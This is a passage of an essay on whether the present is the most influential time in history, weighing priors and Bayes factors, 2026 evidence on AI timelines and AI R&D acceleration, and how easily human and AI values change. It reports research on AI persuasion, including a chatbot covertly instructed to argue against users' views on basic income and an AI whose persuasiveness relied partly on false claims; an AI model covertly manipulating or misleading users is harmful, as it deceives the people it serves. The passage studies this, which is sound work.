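MacAskill's wording of the hinge claim assumes that an astronomical number of people will live. This is why Mogensen thinks that MacAskill changed the subject. If we knew that we lived at the hinge in MacAskill's sense, preventing extinction this century would not be urgent, because the claim implies that humanity survives.

Mogensen proves that it is a mistake to calculate the prior by dividing by the *expected* number of future people. Using the expected number seems an obvious repair to the argument, because even someone who fears that humanity will soon die out can accept that this number is astronomical. Even a modest chance of a vast future makes the average enormous.

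Let N be the number of people who are alive now or will live later, measured in millions. If we knew that N was n, the self-sampling assumption would give each of us a chance of 1/n of being among the million most influential of them. Since we don't know N, we have to weight each possible value by its probability:

Pr(among the top million) = Σ (1/n) × Pr(N = n) = E(1/N)

This is the average of 1/N, which differs from 1/E(N), one divided by the average of N. The two can be very far apart because small populations contribute most to the average of 1/N, while huge ones contribute most to the average of N.

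Mogensen's example is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, N is 7,700, so this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

MacAskill made this mistake in a draft that Mogensen quotes. A 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years gives an average of a million future centuries, so MacAskill put the prior for this century at one in a million. William Kiely, whom Mogensen credits with similar points, noticed that if each of the ten billion centuries in a trillion years has a one in a million chance of being the most influential, the chances add up to 10,000, when they can't add up to more than 1.

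MacAskill admitted the error. He said he should have assumed a large future, because large futures are the ones that matter for a longtermist's decisions. Kiely doubted this. Suppose humanity has to overcome some challenge soon, and will die out if it fails and flourish for billions of years if it succeeds. The people who fail live in a world with a small population, but their choices matter enormously because they could have made that population large.

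Kiely's reply seems right for extinction but helps less with the shaping of values, because nearly all of Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 comes from the possibility that everyone dies soon. If humanity has a vast future, the chance of being among its million most influential people is as small as MacAskill said. The correction therefore supports the Time of Perils view much more strongly than the Value Lock-In view, which assumes a long future.

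Mogensen also considers whether MacAskill could get a low prior by counting only people who have lived so far. There have been at least 100 billion of them, so the prior of being among the million most influential is at most 1 in 100,000. But this can't help someone decide whether to spend money now or later, because nobody can send money to the past. Besides, MacAskill thinks people today have more influence than people at any earlier time.

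### Being early

Shlegeris accepts that our position is very surprising, but he thinks MacAskill is wrong about why. If humanity has a vast future, it is extraordinary to be among the first 100 billion people. Given that we are, also living in the most influential century adds little surprise, because if something like a tenth of those people are alive today, it is only ten times as surprising as being this early.

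A calculation that MacAskill accepted as "exactly right" shows how this works. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ people will ever live. A random person has a 10⁻⁹⁰ chance of being among the ten billion most influential and a 10⁻⁸⁹ chance of being among the 100 billion earliest. By Bayes' rule,

P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × 10⁻⁹⁰ / 10⁻⁸⁹ = P(early | influential) / 10

The astronomical numbers cancel. If there is a 50% chance that a member of the influential group lived early, an early person has a 5% chance of being in that group. The self-sampling assumption still holds, but the result depends almost entirely on whether the most influential people tend to come early.

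Shlegeris gives several reasons to think they do. Early humans were so few that a volcanic eruption might have killed them all. Much later, if people settle the universe, most of them will live in regions that can never affect one another again, so no single disaster could reach everyone. A dangerous period like the one Sagan described falls somewhere in between, and it ends if people invent technology that reduces the risk of extinction almost to zero.

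These reasons mainly concern survival. The corresponding reason for values would be that lock-in becomes possible at some early stage and then prevents later change. The calculation can't establish this, because it is a claim about history and technology.

MacAskill agreed that living so early makes it enormously more likely that we are influential, although by less than Ord's rule implies. Later people will know more, which is a reason to expect them to have more influence. He was also struck that our earliness raises the probability of the hinge claim far more than the familiar arguments about AGI do. But this comparison can mislead. Bacteria have outnumbered humans on Earth by more than 10²⁴ to one, so being human is a priori far more surprising than anything we might learn about AI, yet nobody thinks of it as the main argument for worrying about AI. We already know that we are human,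 just as we already know which century we live in.

### Doomsday and simulations

People who find it too great a coincidence that they live so near the beginning of a vast history can conclude that the history won't be vast. This is the doomsday argument. *Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) works through an example. Suppose the total number of humans will be either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. About 60 billion people were born before you. A random person is a thousand times more likely to have that exact place in the order of births if the total is 100 billion. So the odds in favour of the larger total fall from 19 to 1 to 0.019 to 1, and the probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%.

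One way to resist the shift is to add the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence for worlds with more people, in proportion to their number. This makes the larger population a thousand times more likely, which exactly cancels the shift. To illustrate a strange consequence of the assumption, Bostrom imagines a philosopher who tells physicists not to bother testing two theories of the cosmos, because the one with a trillion times as many observers must be a trillion times more likely.

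MacAskill accepts the self-indication assumption, which weights each possible population by its size, n. The n in the weight cancels the 1/n in the sum, and the result is exactly 1/E(N), the tiny figure that Mogensen rejected. Mogensen is right that the self-sampling assumption alone gives E(1/N), but someone who accepts both assumptions can keep the smaller number until they take account of when they live. Then they must again ask how likely early people are to be influential.

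Mogensen constructs a second doomsday argument based on importance instead of birth order. Suppose ten billion people live during a uniquely dangerous period and matter more to the future than anyone after them. They make up 10% of humanity if the total is 100 billion and 0.01% if it is 100 trillion. Learning that you are one of them therefore raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%, as in the first argument. Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption can't cancel this shift because it already cancels the evidence from your position in space and time.

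The argument fails, though, if people alive now aren't especially important. Mogensen leans towards this view, which means having much less confidence that we can affect the long-run future. This is a serious challenge to the hinge claim because, on this view, we do live early in a dangerous period but may be unable to do anything about it.

The other possibility Shlegeris mentions is that we aren't really early. If later civilisations ran many simulations of their own past, most people who seem to live in the twenty-first century would be inside one. This might make someone less eager to try to influence the far future. But it doesn't show that the people who really live early have little influence, and a larger future would give them more influence as well as producing more simulations.

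Shlegeris also points out that a low prior on being influential is no argument for saving. If money can grow for centuries, people who live early can do far more good than most people who will ever live, simply by investing. The self-sampling assumption makes that just as improbable as being influential through direct spending, because the assumption applies to any property. MacAskill doesn't contradict himself, since his definition of influence leaves investment out. But anyone who rejects the hinge claim because it would make us too special should be equally suspicious of the claim that our savings could transform the distant future.

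### Counting by years, people or progress

A simpler version of the argument from improbability is based only on counting years. Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, supposes that humans will exist for 300,000 years in all and that a long life lasts 100. He argues that a single lifetime is very unlikely to overlap with the most important period in that history, and that people overestimate the importance of their own time. He put the lifetime's share at 0.33%, but it is actually 0.033%, which strengthens his argument.

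Scott Alexander (2024), in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, replied that the right way to count depends on the kind of event. Asteroid strikes are spread evenly over years, so deBoer's method works for the largest strike in human history. Great playwrights are spread over people, and about 7% of everyone who has ever lived is alive today. Inventions and the dangers they bring cluster when technology and the economy are advancing, so a new apocalyptic weapon was always more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in any given century of the Stone Age.

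To measure this clustering, Alexander estimates what share of all economic progress has happened in deBoer's lifetime. World output rose from about $40 trillion a year to about $120 trillion in that time, which is two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms. He thinks proportional growth is a better measure, because raising a harvest from 10 bushels to 100 is a bigger achievement than raising it from 10,000 to 10,100. On a logarithmic scale, the share is about 20%. DeBoer had objected that progress slowed after about 1970, so Alexander also tries productivity and gets a proportional share of about 15%.

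He takes 15% as the prior probability that the most important advance in history so far falls within such a lifetime. There have been two changes on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles the figure to get about a 30% chance of another in our lifetime. As a check, he notes that the industrial revolution was three or four lifetimes ago.

Alexander's estimate is rough. If two events are placed at random along his scale of progress, there is a 28% chance that at least one lands in a stretch covering 15% of it, so doubling 15% introduces little error. The bigger assumption is that future progress will bring revolutions at the same rate as past progress did. Neither of the two actual revolutions happened in deBoer's lifetime, despite all the growth it contained. But Alexander is surely right that years are the wrong unit for events that depend on technology. Even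 a tenth of his estimate would be about a hundred times deBoer's.

### What these priors imply about the transition

Most of the priors in this dispute are about whether the decisive time is now. That is a separate question from whether the transition to transformative AI will be decisive, whenever it comes.

Alexander's 30% is a prior for a change on the scale of transformative AI happening within a lifetime. It doesn't measure how easy values will be to change when that happens. Ord's 5% is likewise a probability for a decisive event in the coming century, and Mogensen's 1 in 77,000 depends on the chance that the present generation is the last.

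MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion applies to people alive now, considered as random members of the human race, and it doesn't transfer to people who live through the transition. Some group of a million people has to be the most influential in history, and if they live during the transition, the transition is an obvious explanation for their influence. One could still apply a uniform prior to the transition, but the natural comparison would be with other revolutions of the same size. If there will be ten of them in all of history, each has a 10% chance of offering the most influence over values. Nobody knows the real number, but it would have to be absurdly large to give a probability close to MacAskill's.

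Two of the arguments apply to the transition whatever its date. Ord's reason for favouring early times applies to any lock-in, since only people who live before it have a chance to influence it. Whether AI will cause a lock-in is a separate question. Shlegeris's point about earliness also applies, because a transition in either 2035 or 2235 would come near the start of history if history lasts a billion years.

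For the same reason, being early doesn't help anyone choose between those two dates. MacAskill makes this point about several distinctive features of the present, such as life on a single planet and rapid growth. He thinks these would make any time in the next few centuries about as influential as today. A donor deciding whether to act in this century or a later one needs a prior over the centuries their money could reach. If there are ten such centuries and we treat them alike, each has a 10% chance of being the most influential, and Ord's argument would give the first a somewhat higher chance.

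## Whether evidence about AI can outweigh a low prior

However low a prior is, strong enough evidence can overcome it. Bayes' rule tells us how strong the evidence has to be. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

Here H is the claim, E is the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after taking E into account. The fraction at the end is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but also comes out positive for one healthy person in 100. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 100 and raises the chance of disease from 0.1% to about 9%.

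### Unlikely claims and suspicious claims

MacAskill accepts that people should often believe very unlikely things. If you shuffle a pack of cards and deal it face up, the chance of getting that exact order was about 1 in 10⁶⁸, yet you should still trust your eyes. But if the cards come out in perfect order, starting with the two of clubs, you should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. A shuffled pack is as likely to produce the perfect order as any other, but the perfect order has another explanation that isn't too far-fetched and would make it likely. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when the apparent evidence for it has another explanation of this kind.

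He thinks the hinge claim is fishy because bad reasoning would explain why people believe it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that we reason badly about such matters, and that bad reasoners conclude that they live at the hinge one time in 100. Suppose also that good reasoners reach this conclusion only when it is true, which has a prior probability of one in 100 million. Someone who reaches the conclusion is then about 110,000 times more likely to have reasoned badly than well.

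With Ord's prior of 5%, however, the same numbers make good reasoning 45 times more likely than bad. So the suspicion depends on the tiny prior and isn't an independent argument against the hinge claim. Someone who starts from a moderate prior has much less reason to be suspicious.

In the card example, the perfect order makes us doubt that the deck was shuffled. Similarly, someone with good evidence of living at the hinge could give up the assumption that influential people are scattered at random through history and still trust their own reasoning, especially since Shlegeris had already offered reasons to expect influential people to live early.

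MacAskill gives two separate reasons to expect bad reasoning. The first is salience, because we can see what is happening around us far more easily than we can imagine future technologies and institutions. He quotes Li Si, who more than two thousand years ago urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states: "This is the one moment in ten thousand ages." Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si was right that the opportunity was unusual, though he exaggerated how unusual. The second is confirmation bias. People who want the world to do more about extinction risk, among whom MacAskill includes himself, would be glad if everyone else thought the risk was high, and this may lead them to overstate it.

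### The factor of ten million

MacAskill then says that moving from a prior of 1 in 100 million to a probability of 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 million. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (a p-value of 0.05) has a Bayes factor of about 3 under reasonable assumptions, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive".

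The calculation is nearly right. The odds have to rise from 1 to 99,999,999 to 1 to 9, a factor of about 11 million. MacAskill gets 10 million because he divides one probability by the other. There is a worse error in his footnote, where he defines the Bayes factor as P(H | E) / P(not H | E). That ratio is the posterior odds, which here would be 1/9 whatever the prior was. He doesn't use this definition in the calculation.

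The answer depends heavily on the prior, as the same calculation shows for the others in this debate:

| Prior | Bayes factor needed to reach 1 in 10 |
|---|---|
| One in a million trillion (MacAskill, if people settle the galaxy) | about 10¹⁷ |
| 1 in 100 million (MacAskill, for a hundred trillion people) | about 11 million |
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill, for the next thousand years) | about 11,000 |
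| 1 in 77,000 (Mogensen) | about 8,600 |
| 5% (Ord) | about 2 |

These priors are for somewhat different claims, so nobody can just pick the most convenient row. But evidence far too weak to overcome the prior for one claim could be more than enough for another.

MacAskill didn't think the arguments for the Value Lock-In or Time of Perils views deserved much more weight than the randomised trial. They were informal and generally didn't rest on data, extrapolated trends or well-understood mechanisms. Few outsiders had criticised them in depth.

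A Bayes factor of ten million is plausible. Reading the winning numbers in a newspaper can convince you that you have won a lottery with one-in-ten-million odds, because newspapers rarely misprint them. The Bayes factor can't be larger than one divided by the chance of seeing the same evidence if the claim were false. If one in ten false claims of this kind comes with an argument that we would find persuasive, finding such an argument gives a Bayes factor of at most 10. MacAskill was therefore right that informal arguments about AI could not overcome his prior. But plain observations can overcome it, because we hardly ever get them wrong.

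### Growth that can't last

The argument MacAskill found strongest on the other side, which he credits to Hanson, begins with such an observation. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, and it can't keep growing that fast for long. Even at 2% a year, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times as large after 10,000 years. According to MacAskill, that is 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy.

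Growth at anything like today's rate must therefore end within several thousand years. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is only one part in 100,000 of its history. MacAskill reasons that anyone who thinks it at least 10% likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should give at least a 10% probability to our living in the most influential 10,000 years. This assumes there won't be many such periods, for example after repeated collapses. Going from one in 100,000 to one in ten requires a Bayes factor of about 11,000, and MacAskill's argument supports that update without any forecast about AI.

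There is also a reason to expect influence and growth to go together. If the future depends on how people handle a few critical technologies, they are more likely to come across one while inventing things quickly.

MacAskill thinks the fact that we live on a single planet should also raise our probability considerably. The economy is small compared with that of an interstellar civilisation, so each person's resources are a larger share of the whole. Anyone can also reach almost everyone else immediately, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. This is more relevant to values than the growth rate is, since a moral or religious movement could still spread to all of humanity. But we may remain on a single planet for tens of thousands of years.

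Neither argument picks out the present century. If we spread MacAskill's 10% evenly over a hundred centuries, each gets 0.1%. MacAskill adds that growth could slow, because the richest economies already seem to be growing more slowly and populations may shrink, and that people might therefore stay on Earth for a very long time. But a slowdown would also make fast growth rarer, which strengthens the argument from growth. If the fast period lasts only five centuries, spreading the 10% over them gives each 2%.

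MacAskill also points out that rapid change can reduce the influence of people who plan for the long term. In a stable world, they can fund projects that few others want to fund because the benefits take centuries to arrive. When technology changes unpredictably, such plans become unreliable. Fast growth is also weak evidence of plasticity, because an economy can double in size while people keep the moral views they grew up with.

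### MacAskill changes his mind

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had become less sceptical. He contrasted the outside view with the inside view. On the outside view, we are very unlikely to live at a crucial moment, and the steady technological progress of the past century should continue. Taking the inside view means examining how things work in detail. This often involves extrapolating trends too, but the most basic ones, which can imply that broader trends will break. In early 2020, for example, anyone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus infections seriously could see that ordinary life was about to change.

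MacAskill said that he had been informally checking which approach made better predictions, and that inside-view reasoning, particularly by certain people in his own community, had consistently been right. His examples were the pandemic, the date of the vaccine, solar power and the progress of AI. Some of these people had bet money on their views and had done far better than the market.

MacAskill also thought the evidence about AI had improved radically. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers had documented how fast computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were growing. Investment was taking AI from a tiny fraction of the economy to quite a large one, which can happen only once. He therefore expected unusually fast progress towards AGI over the next five to ten years.

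The last argument is the best answer to his earlier doubts because, unlike the argument from growth, it picks out a particular decade. It explains why progress would be faster in that decade than before or after, though it doesn't guarantee that AGI will arrive then.

The track record is less convincing. MacAskill wishes he had kept it more formally, and people tend to remember their successes. Even if he forgot no failures, four successes out of four would still leave a one in six chance, by Laplace's rule, that the next prediction fails. The predictions were also about things that people could measure within a few years, such as the price of solar panels. Getting those right is little evidence of skill at judging the long-run importance of events and our power to affect them, which was his worry in 2020.

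MacAskill also admitted that superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, don't share many of his new views and tend to take the outside view. Their disagreement gives some support to his original suspicion that he might be reasoning badly. But their record may not transfer to this question, because, as MacAskill wrote in 2020, we know very little about good forecasting more than a few years ahead.

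So his new evidence falls short of a factor of ten million, but it doesn't need to reach it if one accepts his earlier concession about growth. Someone who gives this century a 0.1% chance of being the most influential needs a factor of about 110 to reach 10%, and someone who starts from 2% needs only about 5. Evidence about AI could plausibly be that strong, but only if it bears on how influential this century is as well as on when transformative AI will arrive.

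### How near the transition looks in late 2026

The evidence about dates has become much stronger since that interview. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long these people take, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) wrote in January that, in its original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue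 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

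Longer horizons are also hard to interpret. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain growth beyond about 30 minutes.

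The bigger doubt is whether success on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He had no comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

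More direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information from the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

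The assessment changed some forecasts sharply. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in that year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought time horizons were doubling about every four months. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

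The group's forecasts deserve attention, but they are not stable. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of its model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group now infers from METR's assessment. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the group's scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would.

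Ord expects a longer wait. In July 2026 his median date for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from about three years to more than a hundred. He was forecasting AI that could take over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress, which is more demanding than automated research. He gave his estimate four months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and thought it conceivable but unlikely that such AI would arrive within nine months.

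These forecasters disagree by about a decade, which matters a great deal for planning a career or a law but is small compared with the timescales in the hinge debate. Even Ord thinks there is about a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within twelve years. In 2021, Karnofsky put the 50% date at 2060.

### What a near date adds to the case

None of this evidence should change the odds much that the transition will be unusually plastic. We would expect to see about the same time horizons whether people's values turn out to be easy or hard to change during the transition, so the Bayes factor is close to 1.

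A near date does make the hinge claim about the present more likely, but only to a limited extent. If the transition is our reason for thinking that people alive now have great influence, the probability is roughly

P(transition soon) × P(transition is the most influential time | transition soon)

Suppose the second term is 20%. If evidence about AI raises the first term from 10% to 80%, the product rises from 2% to 16%. If the second term is one in a million, the product can't exceed one in a million, even if transformative AI is certain to arrive next year.

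Davidson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*. He took the assessment of Anthropic as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only as moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. Drawing conclusions about human values requires an even longer inference, because it depends on how people and institutions respond as well as on what AI can do.

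One finding bears on values, though more on choosing them well than on how easily they change. Newsroom America reports that METR also tested models on work that requires judgement and found them worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Developers can train models by trial and error on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but this is much harder for moral questions. If the gap persists, AI could transform technology before it is much help in deciding which values ought to last.

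## How easily human and AI values change today

To test whether values are becoming easier to change, we need to look at attempts to change people's minds, how institutions respond to large shocks, and how companies train AI systems. We should keep these apart because a company can retrain a model in days, while a legislature may need years to pass a law and a society may need generations to give up a moral belief.

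### How far chatbots move people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

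People who talked to the persuasive AI ended up about 14 points closer to its position than the control group. Ordinary people recruited online as persuaders shifted views by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted views by only 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Some of the debaters later trained against the AI and reached 9.7 points, though that may not be a real improvement.

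The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without that limit and about 12 with it. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims, so false claims seem to have persuaded people too.

Most of the effect then faded. When 2,782 participants rated the positions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, the AI increased donations to charity by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Two points is still a lot for one short chat,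 but for anyone who hopes to shape values, the lasting effect matters more than the initial one.

These participants had also agreed to have the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

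The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

Timing probably explains part of this gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many covert arguments were weeks old by then. If the open conversation's effect faded as much as the AI's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, only about 0.05 would remain several months later.

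The chatbot also had few opportunities to persuade people covertly. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. When the chatbot raised it, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments, but their views didn't shift any more than other participants' views. Ordinary use may offer even fewer chances to persuade people on other subjects. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude touch on politics, policy or social issues, and that users ask how to vote in about 0.01%.

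A determined company might persuade users more effectively than Velez and colleagues did. They kept their instructions restrained, studied one issue, and changed the chatbot's prompt without retraining the model to persuade. But pushing harder would make the persuasion easier to notice. Even their restrained instructions made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

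Neither experiment shows whether people are easier to persuade than their grandparents were. But the persuader has clearly changed, because one AI can hold millions of these conversations at once and each costs very little. In that sense, opinions have become more plastic, even if each person is as hard to persuade as before. However, rival campaigns can use the same AI, and their efforts may largely cancel out.

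### Opinions and values

People can change their opinions without changing their values. In *1. Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are fixed, Ammann (2023) considers someone who wants a yellow box because she thinks there are chocolates in it. When she learns that it is empty, she stops wanting the box but likes chocolate as much as before. Similarly, a voter who cares about poverty might support basic income until someone persuades her that it would push up rents. The AI in the British experiments was persuasive largely because it made so many factual claims, which suggests that it mostly changed people's beliefs about what policies would do.

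Ammann counts a change of values as genuine only if it is substantial, shows up in how the person reasons and acts, and could have gone another way. Moving a slider on a survey is weak evidence of such a change, especially if the person's answer has nearly returned to where it started within a year. The donations are stronger evidence, since people gave up real money, but that effect didn't last either.

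She herself argues that human values do change, because people keep meeting situations they have never considered and can't already have a settled attitude to all of them. This is true in every period, but the transition could be unusual if AI confronts people with many new moral questions in a few years, such as what they owe to a machine that appears to suffer. People would then have to form new views, which may be easier to influence than old ones.

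The experiment on basic income gives this idea only limited support. Velez and colleagues chose the issue partly because few Americans have firm views on it, yet the covert chatbot barely changed participants' views. It changed weak opinions no more than strong ones. The open conversation may have had a bigger effect on people with weaker opinions, but that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Basic income is also much more familiar than the moral status of machines.

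### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Even if single conversations have little effect, chatbots might change people's beliefs through constant use. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn their users' beliefs in training, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs.

In their model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and reports a belief to the AI, which combines all the reports and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. The group will almost certainly fail to reach the truth if

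(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left-hand side is the factor by which confidence grows each time it passes from the AI to everyone and back. If this factor is above 1, repetition makes confidence grow exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate. Later measurements therefore never fully correct the errors in the earliest ones. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. If the factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate approaches the truth.

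The condition looks easy to meet, but it depends on how the AI combines people's beliefs. If the AI simply averaged them, each person's weight would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another and that the AI learns only from them. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking and independent sources of AI knowledge would make the group less likely to go wrong.

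They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played a trusted authority. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. But this mainly shows how language models behave when told to trust an authority.

Their data on real people come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend also turned downward on all three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, the results on all six measures were in the same direction, but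 only two were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know what caused the drops. People's chatbot messages are also a poor guide to what they believe, since someone can stop asking about religion without changing their religious views.

If the loop is real, it would make opinions harder to shift with new evidence. But it would also let whoever retrained a popular chatbot reach all its users at once. The weak effect of the covert chatbot suggests that reaching people this way doesn't yet influence them much.

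### Institutions and critical junctures

Social scientists call a shock a critical juncture if it turns small differences between institutions into large ones. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) summarises a textbook example, the Black Death, from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population, which made labour scarce enough for survivors to demand higher wages. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold pay down, and serfdom there grew stronger. Lords in western Europe did not, so workers gained power and feudalism weakened.

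This summary makes the western lords sound more generous than they were. England passed a law in 1351 to keep wages at their old level, but the authorities couldn't make it work for long. Landowners in both regions wanted much the same thing, and the result depended on how strong they already were.

The Black Death therefore only partly supports the idea that shocks make institutions easy to shape. Institutions changed enormously, but the direction of change depended on the balance of power before the plague, and nobody in 1350 knew that the future of feudalism was at stake. The period was pivotal, but it isn't clear that people at the time could have deliberately steered the outcome. If AI works the same way, the best time to improve an institution may be before the shock arrives.

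Critical junctures are also hard to recognise before they are over. Nagar and Eaves are too confident when they write that AI, if it keeps improving as fast as it has, "will certainly present another critical juncture". We call the Black Death a juncture because we know what followed, and shocks that left institutions mostly unchanged don't become textbook examples. Nagar and Eaves themselves describe a future in which AI improves slowly and spreads quickly, and institutions diverge much less.

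Someone living through a juncture could still look for signs of one, such as countries responding differently to the same shock or people rewriting rules they normally treat as settled. There is some evidence that countries are already diverging. The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister and spent huge sums on chips, while Britain set up an institute to test AI systems for dangers.

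There is less evidence that people are rewriting settled rules. Nagar and Eaves stress how slowly the law reacts. They cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Specific laws covered the first complaint but not the second, so the platforms' response to a new technology depended on old rules. At present, governments seem able to create new institutions for AI fairly easily but change old ones about as slowly as before. This fits MacAskill's view that plastic moments come when people are founding something new.

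### How developers write a model's character

Developers have far more direct control over AI systems. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which teaches it to imitate many kinds of character. They then train it further on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, until it behaves roughly as they want. The leading companies now describe the character they want in long public documents written by a small number of their staff.

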